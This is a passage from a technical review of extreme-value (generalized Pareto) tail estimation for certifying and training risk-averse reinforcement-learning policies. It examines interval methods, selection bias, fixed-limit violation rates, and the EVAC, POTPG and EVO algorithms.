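| 30 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 62 | 1 in 63 |
| 40 | 1 in 850 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 190 |
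| 60 | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 810 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 141,000 | 1 in 4,300 |

At a cost of 30, the change in scale almost cancels the change in shape, so an evaluator with a budget of 30 could rely on any of the three curves. The evaluator would hardly need one, though, because about three of the 200 rollouts would exceed that cost.

### CVaR as the shape approaches one

The CVaR of a fitted tail is (q + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ), where q is the quantile at which the worst fraction begins. In the worked fit, the CVaR of the worst 1% is about 40, and shifting the shape ξ by one standard error either way keeps it between 36 and 47. The range is modest because the 99% quantile, about 33, is not far above the threshold u. When the shape is large, the factor 1/(1 − ξ) makes the CVaR much more sensitive to errors in the shape. The next table keeps the scale σ at 5 to isolate the effect of this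 factor.

| Shape | 99% quantile | CVaR of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 33 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 42 | 73 |
| 0.80 | 53 | 211 |
| 0.90 | 59 | 456 |
| 0.99 | 64 | 4,950 |

The quantile roughly doubles from top to bottom, while the CVaR increases more than a hundredfold. Shape estimates this high can occur by chance. With 20 exceedances and a true shape of 0.5, the estimate exceeds 0.9 about one time in nine under the large-sample approximation.

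*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) fits the tail by the method of moments, which keeps the shape estimate below 0.5 and the factor below 2. This keeps the CVaR estimate from exploding, but also makes it too low whenever the true shape is well above 0.5.

### Symmetric and profile intervals

An evaluator could report an interval and approve the policy only if the upper limit is within the tolerance. The decision then depends heavily on the type of interval.

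The delta method treats the estimated probability as a linear function of the shape and scale near their estimates. It combines the derivatives above with the variances and covariance of the two parameters, which gives a standard error of 7.7 in 10,000, nearly three times the estimate. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Analysts can also calculate the interval for the logarithm of the probability and convert the limits back to probabilities.

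The profile likelihood interval contains every probability whose best-fitting curve has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the maximum. It depends on the individual costs, so the table uses 20 invented exceedances, the highest being 47, with a fitted shape of 0.1 and scale of 5. All three intervals treat the fraction of rollouts above the threshold as known.

| 95% interval for P(C > 60) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
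|---|---|---|
| Delta method | −1.2 in 1,000 | 1.8 in 1,000 |
| Delta method on the logarithm | 1 in 800,000 | 62 in 1,000 |
| Profile likelihood | 0 | 7 in 1,000 |

The delta method gives a negative lower limit, which is impossible for a probability, and its upper limit is only about a quarter of the profile limit. Computing the delta interval on the log scale keeps the lower limit positive but raises the upper limit about 35-fold. The profile interval is the same on either scale. Its lower limit is zero because a curve with a ceiling of exactly 60 fits almost as well as the best one. All three upper limits are above the tolerance of 1 in 1,000, so these 200 rollouts do not justify approval, even though the point estimate is below the tolerance.

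Belzile and Davison call symmetric intervals for such quantities potentially "appallingly bad" and warn that a transformation can also perform very badly. In their simulations, profile intervals had adequate coverage overall but showed small-sample bias when extrapolated too far. A higher-order correction gave wider intervals with more accurate error rates, but it needed slightly larger samples to work well. For the Venezuelan rainfall record, it changed the interval from 109–247 mm to 120–261 mm.

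If a record ends because of a disaster, treating it as a sample of fixed length biases the estimated risk upwards. Belzile and Davison included the 410 mm of rain that fell on one day in December 1999 and tested whether the median fifty-year maximum could be that high. The standard likelihood gave a p-value of 0.095, and a likelihood that allowed for the stopping rule gave 0.019. An evaluator who stops testing at the first catastrophic rollout needs a similar adjustment.

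### Missing tail information in light and heavy tails

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how uncertainty about a distribution's tail affects a risk calculated from that distribution. They estimated the probability that a sum of independent variables exceeds a high level, given only a sample of the individual variables. An episode's cost is likewise a sum of step costs, although step costs are rarely independent.

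The results depend on how a large sum arises. With light tails, such as those of the normal or exponential distribution, a large sum usually comes from many terms that are each somewhat above average, and ordinary data contain plenty of information about such terms. With heavy tails, it usually comes from one enormous term. If the sample contains no term that large, the calculation leaves out the main cause of large sums.

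One test removed the highest 0.1% of each variable's distribution and recalculated a probability of about 1 in 100,000. For Student's t distributions with 2.5 and 4 degrees of freedom, nearly all of the probability disappeared. Another test used resampling from observed data to estimate the probability of an event involving the sum of ten variables, again about 1 in 100,000. With light tails, a thousand observations gave usable but noisy estimates. With heavy tails, most estimates were far too low even with 100,000 observations, and they became comparable to the light-tailed ones only with a million.

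The bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled data to produce an interval, had the same weakness. For normal variables, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value over 90% of the time, even with only 100 observations. But at that sample size the intervals were about 10,000 times as wide as the probability itself, which made it clear that the estimate was useless. For Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom, the intervals' coverage was far from 95% with fewer than 10 million observations.

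Huang and colleagues then fitted a GPD to the tail of each resample, which improved coverage in most settings. The true probability was 5.7 in 100 million. When they fitted the highest 0.5% of a million observations, 97% of the intervals contained the true value, and their average width was about 2.5 times that value. When they fitted the highest 5%, none of the intervals contained it. Those intervals were only about an eighth as wide as the true value, but they were centred on the wrong number because the GPD did not match the t distribution so far from its extreme tail. With this lower threshold, coverage fell as the sample grew.

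They suggest first estimating the shape to check whether the tail is heavy. If it is, the sample should be clearly larger than the number of terms in the sum divided by the target probability. If that is impossible, the decision should allow for a substantial underestimate. Their preferred shape estimator correctly identified heavy tails from 10,000 observations but could not reliably rank them by severity. With the 20 exceedances in the worked example, even this check is unavailable, because the interval for the shape includes both bounded and very heavy tails.

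### When the interval itself may be wrong

Suppose an evaluator estimates a risk of one in a million, with a 95% interval only 10% either side. Ahn and colleagues point out that the 5% chance of error then matters far more than the estimate. Let δ₀ be the chance that the interval misses the true probability p, and δ its relative half-width. A fully cautious evaluator assumes that a violation is certain whenever the interval is wrong, which gives an overall risk of

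δ₀ + (1 − δ₀)(1 + δ)p.

With δ₀ = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and p = 1 in a million, this is just over 5%, or about 50,000 times the estimate.

A much milder assumption than certain disaster leads to a similar conclusion. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 when the interval is wrong, those cases contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, to the overall risk. They would contribute less than the original estimate only if their true risk were below 1 in 50,000. The 5% is the method's long-run failure rate, and the chance that one particular interval is wrong may differ. But an evaluator who certifies many policies will still get wrong intervals at about that rate.

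Ahn and colleagues recommend making δ₀ about as small as p. The required sample size grows only logarithmically as δ₀ shrinks. In their bound for counting, lowering δ₀ from 5% to one in a million multiplies the sample size by about four. For a fitted tail, however, a smaller δ₀ protects only against sampling error, not against a misplaced threshold or a failure mode that never appeared in the sample.

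### Limits that costs exceed too often

Engineers might use a fitted tail to set a limit that only one rollout in 1,000 should exceed, such as the damage a robot's casing must withstand. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, show that the true exceedance rate will usually be higher, even if the model is correct.

The exponential case shows why. Suppose excesses have a mean θ, which engineers estimate as θ̂ by averaging k of them. To allow a rate r, they set the limit at an excess of θ̂ log(1/r). The next excess passes it with probability r^(θ̂/θ). Underestimating the mean raises this probability by more than an equal overestimate lowers it, so the errors do not cancel. Averaging over all possible samples gives a true rate of

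[1 + (1/k)log(1/r)]^(−k).

With 20 exceedances and r = 1 in 100, the result is 1.6 in 100. In the worked evaluation, one rollout in ten is an exceedance, so a limit meant to fail in 1 rollout per 1,000 would fail in 1.6 per 1,000, even if the engineers knew that the shape parameter was zero.

The table gives the true rate for several models when the stated rate is 1 in 1,000 observations.

| Model | 10 observations | 20 observations | 50 observations | 100 observations |
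|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, or Pareto with one unknown parameter | 5.2 in 1,000 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| Normal or lognormal | 10.4 in 1,000 | 4.2 in 1,000 | 2.0 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Weibull, probability-weighted moments | 12.9 in 1,000 | 5.8 in 1,000 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1.7 in 1,000 |
| Weibull, maximum likelihood | 32.4 in 1,000 | 7.5 in 1,000 | 2.7 in 1,000 | 1.7 in 1,000 |

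Extra unknown parameters and a less accurate estimator increase the true violation rate, but a heavier tail alone does not. For example, taking the exponential of an exponential variable produces a Pareto variable with a much heavier tail, but the true rate stays the same because the limit is transformed along with the data.

Pitera and Schmidt (2022), in *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails*, ran a similar test. They repeatedly fitted a GPD to 50 tail observations drawn from an exact GPD with a shape of 0.05, and used each fit to set a limit that 5% of new tail observations should exceed. About 6% exceeded it. When they used the empirical quantile of the same observations as the limit, the rate was close to 7%. Both methods therefore understated the risk, but tail fitting understated it less. Limits based on CVaR were similarly biased.

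Engineers can correct for this by aiming for a stricter rate. For the exponential case, Gerrard and Tsanakas derive a target rate of exp{−k[r^(−1/k) − 1]}, where r is the desired rate and k is the number of data points used in the fit. To achieve 1 in 100 with 20 exceedances, engineers would set the limit for about 1 in 177. To achieve 1 in 1,000 with ten observations, they would set it for about 1 in 20,000.

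A second remedy is to replace the fitted curve with a predictive distribution, which averages the model over plausible parameter values. Gerrard and Tsanakas show that this achieves exactly the stated rate for a wide class of models. A GPD with both shape and scale unknown falls outside that class, but simulations support using it there too. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) used samples of 500 observations, representing 50 years of data, to predict maxima over periods from 100 to 100,000 years. Predictive distributions did much better than the maximum likelihood fit alone, which gave predictions so concentrated that the largest maxima exceeded them too often.

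### Choosing the policy that looks safest

A developer with several candidate policies may choose the one with the lowest estimated risk. Even if every estimate R̂ⱼ is unbiased, the lowest of them is biased downwards:

E[min R̂ⱼ] ≤ min E[R̂ⱼ].

Suppose ten policies all have a true shape of 0.1 and a true scale of 5, and the developer evaluates each on its own 20 exceedances. There is about an 82% chance that at least one shape estimate is a full standard error too low, which makes a cost above the budget of 60 look practically impossible. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates is about 1.5 standard errors too low, at −0.28. The fitted ceiling is then about 44, so a violation appears impossible, although its true probability is 2.8 in 10,000.

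The choice can also favour the more dangerous policy. A policy with shape 0.35 and scale 4.1 has five times the true risk of one of these ten. With 20 exceedances each, the more dangerous policy has the lower shape estimate about a quarter of the time.

Running fresh rollouts of the chosen policy and estimating its risk from those alone removes the selection bias. This doubles the number of rollouts for only one of the ten policies. The other errors of a small-sample fit remain.

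Training also searches for the lowest estimate. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's algorithm, for example, aims to find the policy parameters that minimise the estimated CVaR. The algorithm simulates new rollouts at each update, so a lucky sample does not keep making the same policy look safer than it is. The bias returns if the developer saves many versions of the policy during training and keeps the one with the lowest recorded estimate.

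### Repeated updates against a noisy estimate

Suppose a training algorithm adjusts a penalty weight λ after each batch of rollouts, with step size η and tolerance r₀ = 1 in 1,000:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(P̂ − r₀)},

where P̂ is the estimated probability of a violation. Let the policy's true risk be exactly 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to a shape of about 0.29. The penalty should then stay where it is. But a shape estimate one standard error too low gives a P̂ of about 1 in 25,000, and one that is one standard error too high gives about 1 in 380. The first lowers the penalty by about 0.00096η, and the second raises it by about 0.0016η.

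After several low estimates, the penalty is too weak and the policy takes more risk, so violations can become more common before any estimate reflects the increase. One high estimate can then undo several reductions in the penalty. The policy becomes overcautious and gives up reward until low estimates weaken the penalty again. Training can therefore alternate between violations and excess caution even if the estimates are right on average.

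Directly minimising an estimated CVaR is also sensitive to individual rollouts. The highest costs strongly influence the method of moments, so each update may depend mainly on one or two rollouts, which change from batch to batch.

A smaller step size or an average over recent batches reduces the noise. The average of ten independent estimates has about a third of the standard deviation of a single estimate. But the average includes estimates for policies up to nine updates old, so the algorithm is slower to detect a real increase in risk.

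## Training algorithms that act on a fitted tail

The penalty rule in the last example was invented, but at least four published training algorithms also refit a tail as they train. EVAC (NS and colleagues, 2024) fits the tail of the returns that a neural network predicts. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) introduced POTPG, which minimises a GPD estimate of CVaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended POTPG to neural-network policies in October 2026. EVO (Gao and colleagues) uses a GPD to tighten the budget on the mean cost.

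| Algorithm | Data behind each fit | Threshold | Role of the fit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAC | 50 or 100 draws from a predicted distribution | 96% quantile | Supplies the tail of the training targets |
| POTPG | 1,000 to 10,000 simulated episodes | Chosen by tests, 79% to 98% quantile | Estimates the CVaR to minimise |
| Neural-network extension | 50,000 to 400,000 simulated episodes | Chosen by tests, 80% to 99% quantile | Estimates the CVaR to minimise |
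| EVO | 10 to 100 samples | Mean cost | Sets a safety margin below the budget |

The amount of data varies by a factor of up to 40,000, so a good result for one algorithm is weak evidence for another.

### EVAC: a tail fitted to predictions

EVAC does not fit its GPD to observed rollouts. It has a critic, a neural network that predicts a whole distribution of returns for each state and action. (A return here is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted.) NS and colleagues reverse the sign of the rewards so that the worst outcomes lie in the upper tail. Two further networks give the shape and scale of a GPD for each state and action. Each training step then works as follows:

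1. Draw a return for the next state. With probability 0.96, take it from the part of the critic's prediction below the 96% quantile. Otherwise, draw an excess from the GPD and add it to that quantile.
2. Discount this return and add the reward just observed, which gives a training target.
3. Move the critic's predicted quantiles towards such targets.
4. Draw 50 or 100 values from the critic's upper tail and adjust the GPD to make them more likely.
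5. Change the policy to improve the average of the worst 5% of predicted returns.

The fit is partly circular because step 4 fits the GPD to the critic's upper tail, which the critic learned from the GPD in step 1. Extra draws in step 4 make the fit less noisy but add no observations of rare events. New information about the environment comes only from the observed transition, through the next state in step 1 and the reward in step 2.

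NS and colleagues tested EVAC on standard tasks with an added rare penalty. A simulated robot that exceeds a speed or angle limit, or enters a hazard, has a 5% chance of a penalty at each step (3% in one task). They compared EVAC with three methods that use the same kind of critic without a GPD. The table gives averages over five trained agents.

| Task | Unsafe steps, EVAC | Unsafe steps, best other method | Reward, EVAC | Reward, highest of the others |
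|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 16.6% | 1,502 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11.1% | 257 | 374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 14.8% | 173 | 588 |
| Navigation, one large hazard | 0.0% | 10.9% | 5.71 | 5.55 |
| Navigation, several small hazards | 2.6% | 12.9% | 5.61 | 5.51 |

EVAC spent much less time in unsafe states on every task, although on Walker2d it earned less than a third of the highest reward. It also stayed safer when the penalty became rarer. With a 3% penalty on HalfCheetah, EVAC was unsafe in 6.4% of steps, compared with 30.2% for the one alternative tested.

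But the results depend heavily on the threshold. When NS and colleagues lowered it from the 96% to the 90% quantile on HalfCheetah, the share of unsafe steps rose from 2.9% to 35.2%, worse than two of the three methods without a GPD. Yet the reported average of the worst 5% of returns improved from 157 to 184. The paper defines this average using the critic's predicted quantiles, so the critic with the lower threshold probably overestimated returns in the tail.

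NS and colleagues also compared predictions with outcomes directly, by running each trained policy repeatedly from one starting state and measuring the average gap between the quantiles of the predicted and actual returns. EVAC's gap was 14.9 on HalfCheetah, 0.6 on Hopper and 3.3 on Walker2d, while the other methods' gaps were between 22 and 87. This is encouraging, but each method was predicting the returns of a different policy, and a policy that avoids the penalised states has steadier returns, which are easier to predict. The average over all quantiles can also be small when the error in the highest few is large.

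### POTPG: minimising a GPD estimate of CVaR

POTPG fits its GPD to the total costs of simulated episodes. At each update it simulates n episodes, chooses a threshold with the ordered tests of Bader and colleagues, fits a GPD and calculates the CVaR. It then changes one policy parameter by a small amount ε, simulates another n episodes and repeats the calculation with the same threshold. The slope for parameter i is

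[Ĵ(θ + εeᵢ) − Ĵ(θ)]/ε,

where Ĵ is the estimated CVaR, θ is the list of policy parameters and eᵢ changes only the ith. The algorithm does this for every parameter and then moves θ in the direction that lowers the CVaR.

Both sets of episodes use the same random numbers, so most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the change in policy. Keeping the threshold fixed prevents the jumps described earlier from affecting the slope, although the threshold can still jump between updates.

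Davar and colleagues first tested POTPG on costs drawn from an exact GPD with a shape of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The policy's single parameter, θ, set the scale to (θ − 0.4)² + 2. The aim was to minimise the CVaR of the worst 0.2% of costs. Each update used 2,000 costs, so averaging the worst 0.2% used only about four of them. Over 50 runs, POTPG approached the best value, θ = 0.4, faster than averaging did, and its advantage grew as the shape increased.

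In this test, the policy changes only the scale, so θ = 0.4 also minimises the mean, the median and every other quantile. An algorithm could therefore find the best policy even if its estimate of the shape were badly wrong, as long as its tail estimate rose and fell with the scale.

In the second, harder test, a bank has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to purchase a share at a fixed price in 26 weeks. The bank loses money if the share price rises sharply. Each week it can hold shares to offset small price changes and buy other options to offset part of the risk from large changes, but those options are expensive. The policy's one parameter is the fraction of the risk from large changes to offset, and the cost is the bank's shortfall at the end.

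Davar and colleagues first found the best value of the parameter by simulating a million episodes at each of several values and averaging the 1,000 highest costs at each. This average, the CVaR of the worst 0.1%, was lowest, at 40.4, when the bank offset about 60% of the risk. They then ran POTPG and the averaging method 100 times each, with either 1,000 or 10,000 episodes per estimate.

POTPG had much smaller errors than the averaging method in both the parameter and the CVaR. The gap was wider with 1,000 episodes, of which the averaging method uses only one or two. Because Davar and colleagues compared the estimates with a separate, much larger simulation, this is direct evidence that a fitted tail can estimate CVaR better than averaging. But neither method's error in the parameter fell to zero as training continued, which they attribute to the bias of both estimates in finite samples.

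POTPG fits the GPD by the method of moments, which was more stable than maximum likelihood in unreported tests. This choice disables a safeguard taken from Troop and colleagues, which discards any fit with a shape above 0.9. Moment estimates of the shape are always below 0.5, so the rule never discards a fit and, as the published pseudocode is written, the algorithm never falls back on averaging the worst costs.

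Training also requires a lot of data. With 1,000 episodes per estimate, two estimates per update and 500 updates, one run simulates a million episodes, as many as the brute-force calculation used for one value of the parameter.

### The extension to neural networks

POTPG needs a separate simulation for each policy parameter, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's main experiment uses a network with four hidden layers of 56 units, or about 9,900 parameters, so they calculate all the slopes at once by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through each step of a computation. Here, the computation goes from the network's parameters to the individual costs, then to the mean and variance of the excesses, then to the shape and scale, and finally to the CVaR estimate.

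The threshold stays fixed during this calculation. Pérez Mendoza and Godin prove that the resulting slopes are exact for the sample if no cost lies exactly on the threshold. They also prove that the CVaR estimate converges to the true value, but only if the excesses follow a GPD exactly, with a shape below 0.5, and the number of exceedances grows without limit. They note that passing a goodness-of-fit test does not establish that the excesses follow a GPD exactly.

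If no threshold passes the tests, the algorithm averages the worst observed costs instead. The paper does not report how often this happened. The algorithm also restricts the shape parameter to between 0 and 0.5, so it never fits a tail with an upper limit.

This restriction helps to explain how the fit can steady training. When the moment estimate of the shape is negative, the algorithm sets it to zero and uses the average excess ȳ as the scale. The estimated CVaR of the worst fraction α is then

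u + ȳ[1 + log((k/n)/α)].

The update now gives the highest-cost episode no more weight than one just above the threshold. It is also less noisy. With 50,000 episodes and a threshold at the 90% quantile, 5,000 episodes contribute to an estimate for the worst 0.1%, whereas averaging the worst 0.1% directly uses only 50. When the shape parameter is positive, the estimate also depends on the variance of the excesses, which gives the highest costs more influence.

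Pérez Mendoza and Godin began with another test in which the policy controls only the scale of a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). After 100 updates, their algorithm had brought two parameters to within about 0.01 of their best values. The parameters followed a similar path when the algorithm averaged the worst costs instead.

In the main experiment, a network hedges a call option over 63 trading days. With the paper's settings, the share price jumps upwards in about 2.5% of episodes, which can cause very large losses. The researchers trained networks to minimise the CVaR of the worst 0.1%, estimated with either the GPD or averaging. In four runs of each, the GPD version improved faster during about the first 15 passes through the data and varied less between runs. After about 20 passes, the two had similar CVaRs on validation data.

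They then tested the trained policies on 100,000 ordinary episodes and on 3,000 extreme ones. An episode counted as extreme if the option's payout was in the highest 0.1%.

| Hedging loss | Ordinary episodes, averaging | Ordinary episodes, GPD | Extreme episodes, averaging | Extreme episodes, GPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
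| 95% quantile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

Training on the GPD estimate cut the mean loss in extreme episodes by 43% with no clear harm to ordinary performance. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against interpreting this as an equal reduction in overall risk. They selected the extreme episodes by the option's payout, so these are not necessarily the episodes in which each policy lost most. The two methods had similar validation CVaRs, which suggests a smaller difference in the quantity both were trained to minimise.

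The advantage in extreme episodes appeared with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training episodes, and neither method improved steadily with more data. Even the smallest of these samples is 250 times the size of a 200-rollout evaluation.

### How EVO tightens the budget

EVO works with far fewer samples. It builds on CPO, which maximises reward subject to a limit on expected cost while keeping each new policy close to the last. EVO sets its threshold at the current mean cost and fits a GPD by maximum likelihood to the amounts by which individual costs exceed it. It then reads off a quantile of the fitted excesses,

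m = (σ/ξ)[(1 − νn/k)^(−ξ) − 1],

where k of the n costs exceed the mean, and ν is the extra probability that the constraint should cover beyond the mean. The new constraint is

J_C + m ≤ d.

The mean cost must therefore stay below the budget by a margin m. Suppose 8 of 20 costs exceed the mean, the fitted shape is 0.1 and the scale is 10. With ν = 0.2, the margin is the median of the fitted excesses, about 7.2. If the budget is 25, the mean cost can be at most 17.8.

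The algorithm calculates m before it updates the policy. The direction of the update comes from expected costs, as in CPO, so the tail fit changes how far the mean cost must fall but does not identify which actions lead to extreme costs. In POTPG, the tail estimate determines the direction of the update.

EVO also adjusts ν during training. With α as a learning rate, the rule is

ν ← max{0, ν + α(J_C − d)}.

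The margin therefore tends to grow while the mean exceeds the budget and to shrink while the mean is within it. If ν reaches zero, the margin disappears and the constraint is the same as CPO's. Nobody chooses a quantile in advance, although the constraint looks like a limit on one.

EVO fits a second GPD, which describes unusually good outcomes, to the reward advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. It gives each stored sample a priority equal to the sum of its quantile levels under the cost and reward fits, and replays samples in proportion to their priority. Rare failures and rare successes therefore appear more often in replay than in the original data.

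Gao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected cost after an update:

J_C(new) ≤ d − m + B,

where B allows for the change in policy. CPO has the same bound without m. If m is at least as large as B, the new policy's expected cost is within budget.

The proof does not depend on the GPD fit being accurate. Any margin of the same size would give the same guarantee, which concerns the mean and not the tail. The required margin, B, can also be very large. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and its limit on policy change, B can reach about 1,400 times ε, the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. An ε of only 0.02 could then require a margin of 28, more than the whole budget of 25.

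The proof of a second theorem, on the probability of a violation, has two weaknesses. First, to find the probability that a cost is below the mean, it inserts the mean into the fitted GPD, although that GPD describes only excesses above the mean. Second, it compares an upper bound on the violation probability for EVO with one for methods that constrain the mean, but a smaller upper bound does not prove that the probability itself is smaller.

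### EVO's experimental results

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on four navigation and four speed-limit tasks, training each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost budget of 25. On the navigation tasks, where the initial policies break the constraint, EVO quickly brought its average cost within budget and kept it there. On the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within budget on average throughout. They describe its returns as comparable to CPO's, though CPO exceeded the budget on PointGoal1. WCSAC, which models costs with a normal distribution, significantly violated the constraint on CarCircle1 and HalfCheetah.

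They also scored each method over the whole of training by dividing its average return by the fraction of episodes that were violations, with a small constant added to the fraction to avoid division by zero. They normalised these scores so that the five methods' scores add up to about one on each task.

| Task | EVO | CPO | Highest score among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.212 (Simmer) |
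| CarCircle1 | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.229 (Saute) |
| PointGoal1 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.192 (Saute) |
| PointCircle1 | 0.236 | 0.186 | 0.211 (WCSAC) |
| Ant | 0.250 | 0.132 | 0.245 (Saute) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.233 | 0.166 | 0.231 (Saute) |
| Humanoid | 0.219 | 0.168 | 0.214 (Simmer) |
| Swimmer | 0.213 | 0.159 | 0.214 (Saute) |

EVO had the highest score on seven of the eight tasks. Its lead was clear on the two goal tasks and PointCircle1 but tiny on most of the others, where Saute and Simmer, which fit no tail, nearly matched it. Those two methods give the policy the remaining budget as an input, so that it can respond as the budget runs out. Chemingui and colleagues reran EVO's public code on the navigation tasks over six seeds and also found a low violation rate, with about 99% of late episodes within budget, though returns were low on the two goal tasks.

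Gao and colleagues varied the number of samples used for the fit between 10 and 100. Larger samples generally improved safety. On PointCircle1, ten samples were enough for low costs and good returns. On PointGoal1, EVO met the constraint consistently with more than 20. The fitting took less than ten seconds out of about 12 hours of training.

These results favour EVO as a training method but also suggest it does not need an accurate shape estimate. Even if all ten samples were exceedances, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.35 for a true shape of 0.1, too large to tell a bounded tail from a very heavy one.

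Three ablations, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, give some evidence about why EVO works:

- Replacing the fitted margin with a constant quantile constraint kept costs within budget but lowered the return.
- Replaying samples without the extreme priorities worsened performance.
- Fitting the GPD without samples from earlier policies raised the variance of the fit.

The first ablation shows that changing the margin during training helps. But EVO's margin changes both because ν responds to the mean cost and because the algorithm refits the GPD. A version that kept the rule for ν but took the margin directly from the sorted excesses would separate the two effects.

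Gao and colleagues also checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and found that the GPD generally fitted the training data better than a normal distribution did. They acknowledge that the GPD may fit poorly when extreme costs differ little from ordinary ones, and suggest transforming the data to widen the difference. A normal distribution is easy to improve on here, because it is symmetric and episode costs often are not. The comparison also covers only costs that had already occurred.

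### Does the fit reduce variance?

Gao and colleagues claim that EVO estimates a high quantile with lower variance than quantile regression, which estimates it directly from all the costs. Their proof uses the standard large-sample variance of a sample quantile at level τ,

τ(1 − τ)/(Nf²),

where N is the number of observations and f is the density at the quantile. For quantile regression, the level is μ + ν, where μ is the fraction of costs below the threshold. For EVO, it is the corresponding level among the excesses, ν/(1 − μ). The density of all costs at that point is 1 − μ times the density of the excesses. Dividing EVO's variance by that of quantile regression gives

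ν/(μ + ν).

With the threshold at the median and the target at the 95% quantile, μ = 0.5 and ν = 0.45. The ratio is 0.47, an apparent reduction of 53%.

However, the calculation uses the same N for both methods. If quantile regression uses 200 costs, only about 100 of them exceed the median and can be used in the tail fit. Correcting for this doubles the ratio to 0.95, which leaves a reduction of about 5%. That reduction appears only because the proof treats the median as known exactly, and it disappears when the median is estimated from the same costs.

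The formula also contains no shape or scale parameter. It gives the variance of a quantile read from sorted data, so the proof compares two ways of reading the same quantile and does not cover a fitted GPD.

A fairer test uses the maximum likelihood variances given earlier. It assumes that the excesses over the median follow an exact GPD with a shape of 0.1, and it includes the uncertainty in the fraction of costs above the threshold. The variance of the fitted quantile is then about 37% lower than that of the sample quantile at the 95% level, and about 62% lower at the 99.9% level. The claim is therefore right in this ideal case, although the proof does not establish it.

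Lower variance is useful only if the bias is small. Huang and colleagues' intervals, for example, were narrow but misplaced. Setting the threshold at the mean or median makes bias more likely.

NS and colleagues make the same argument for EVAC. With a threshold at the 96% quantile and a target at the 99% quantile, their formulas imply a 97% reduction. Counting only the exceedances lowers the reduction to 24%, and allowing for uncertainty in the threshold eliminates it. The argument is also less relevant to EVAC because EVAC can draw any number of samples from its critic. Its main risk is that the critic's predicted tail is wrong.

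### Multiplying old costs by a policy ratio

EVO enlarges its small samples with costs from earlier policies. It multiplies each old cost by a policy ratio, whereas standard importance sampling weights the rollout by that ratio.

Suppose an old policy takes a dangerous shortcut in 10% of rollouts. Those rollouts have a cost of 100, and the rest have a cost of 0. The table compares the two corrections for a new policy that takes the shortcut less often and for one that takes it more often.

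| New policy takes the shortcut in | Standard correction | Multiplying the costs | Mean cost under either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of rollouts | 5% of rollouts cost 100 | 10% of rollouts cost 50 | 5 |
| 20% of rollouts | 20% of rollouts cost 100 | 10% of rollouts cost 200 | 20 |

Multiplying each cost by its ratio gives the correct mean because the average of these products under the old policy equals the average cost under the new one. The same is not true of quantiles or tail probabilities. With a budget of 60, none of the multiplied costs in the first row would exceed the budget, although the true violation rate is 5%. With a budget of 150, the multiplied costs in the second row would exceed it in 10% of rollouts, although no rollout can cost more than 100.

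The error is small when the old and new policies are nearly the same. For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, one update at EVO's limit on policy change typically alters the ratio by about 14%. Ten such updates in the same direction can alter it by a factor of four. The multiplication also adds variation. If every rollout had a cost of exactly 20, the multiplied costs would still vary, and a GPD fitted to them would describe a tail that the actual costs do not have.

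EVO's formula also uses the ratio for a single action instead of the product of ratios over the whole episode. This avoids very large weights but does not correct for differences in the policy's other actions.

The ablation on old samples does not address these problems. Adding samples to a fit usually lowers its variance whether or not they represent the current policy. An accuracy test would compare both versions of the fit against a large set of fresh rollouts.

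### A noisy fit as a safety margin

One could accept all these criticisms of EVO and still argue that the fit helps training. The margin m is never negative, so even a bad fit cannot make the constraint looser than CPO's. If two policies have the same mean cost, the same ν and the same fraction of costs above the mean, the one with more widely spread high costs also gets a larger margin, whereas a Lagrange multiplier based on the mean would be the same for both.

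The margin can also be fairly stable when it is taken from a middle quantile of the excesses. The next table shows the margin at three quantiles of the excesses for 20 invented exceedances, with a fitted shape of 0.1 and scale of 10. It also shows how the margin changes if the shape moves by about one standard error and the scale moves in the opposite direction, as it usually does.

| Quantile of the excesses | Shape −0.15, scale 12.3 | Shape 0.10, scale 10 | Shape 0.35, scale 7.7 |
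|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 95% | 30 | 35 | 41 |
| 99% | 41 | 58 | 89 |

At the median of the excesses, the error changes the margin by only about one unit. In the earlier example, the same error changed the estimated probability of a cost above 60 from 1 in 15 billion to 1 in 810. The small change in the margin helps explain how EVO can train well with 20 samples, which are too few to estimate the probability of a rare violation reliably. At the 95% and 99% quantiles, the margins exceed the budget of 25, so the algorithm tries only to reduce cost. This makes the policy cautious even when its true risk is low.

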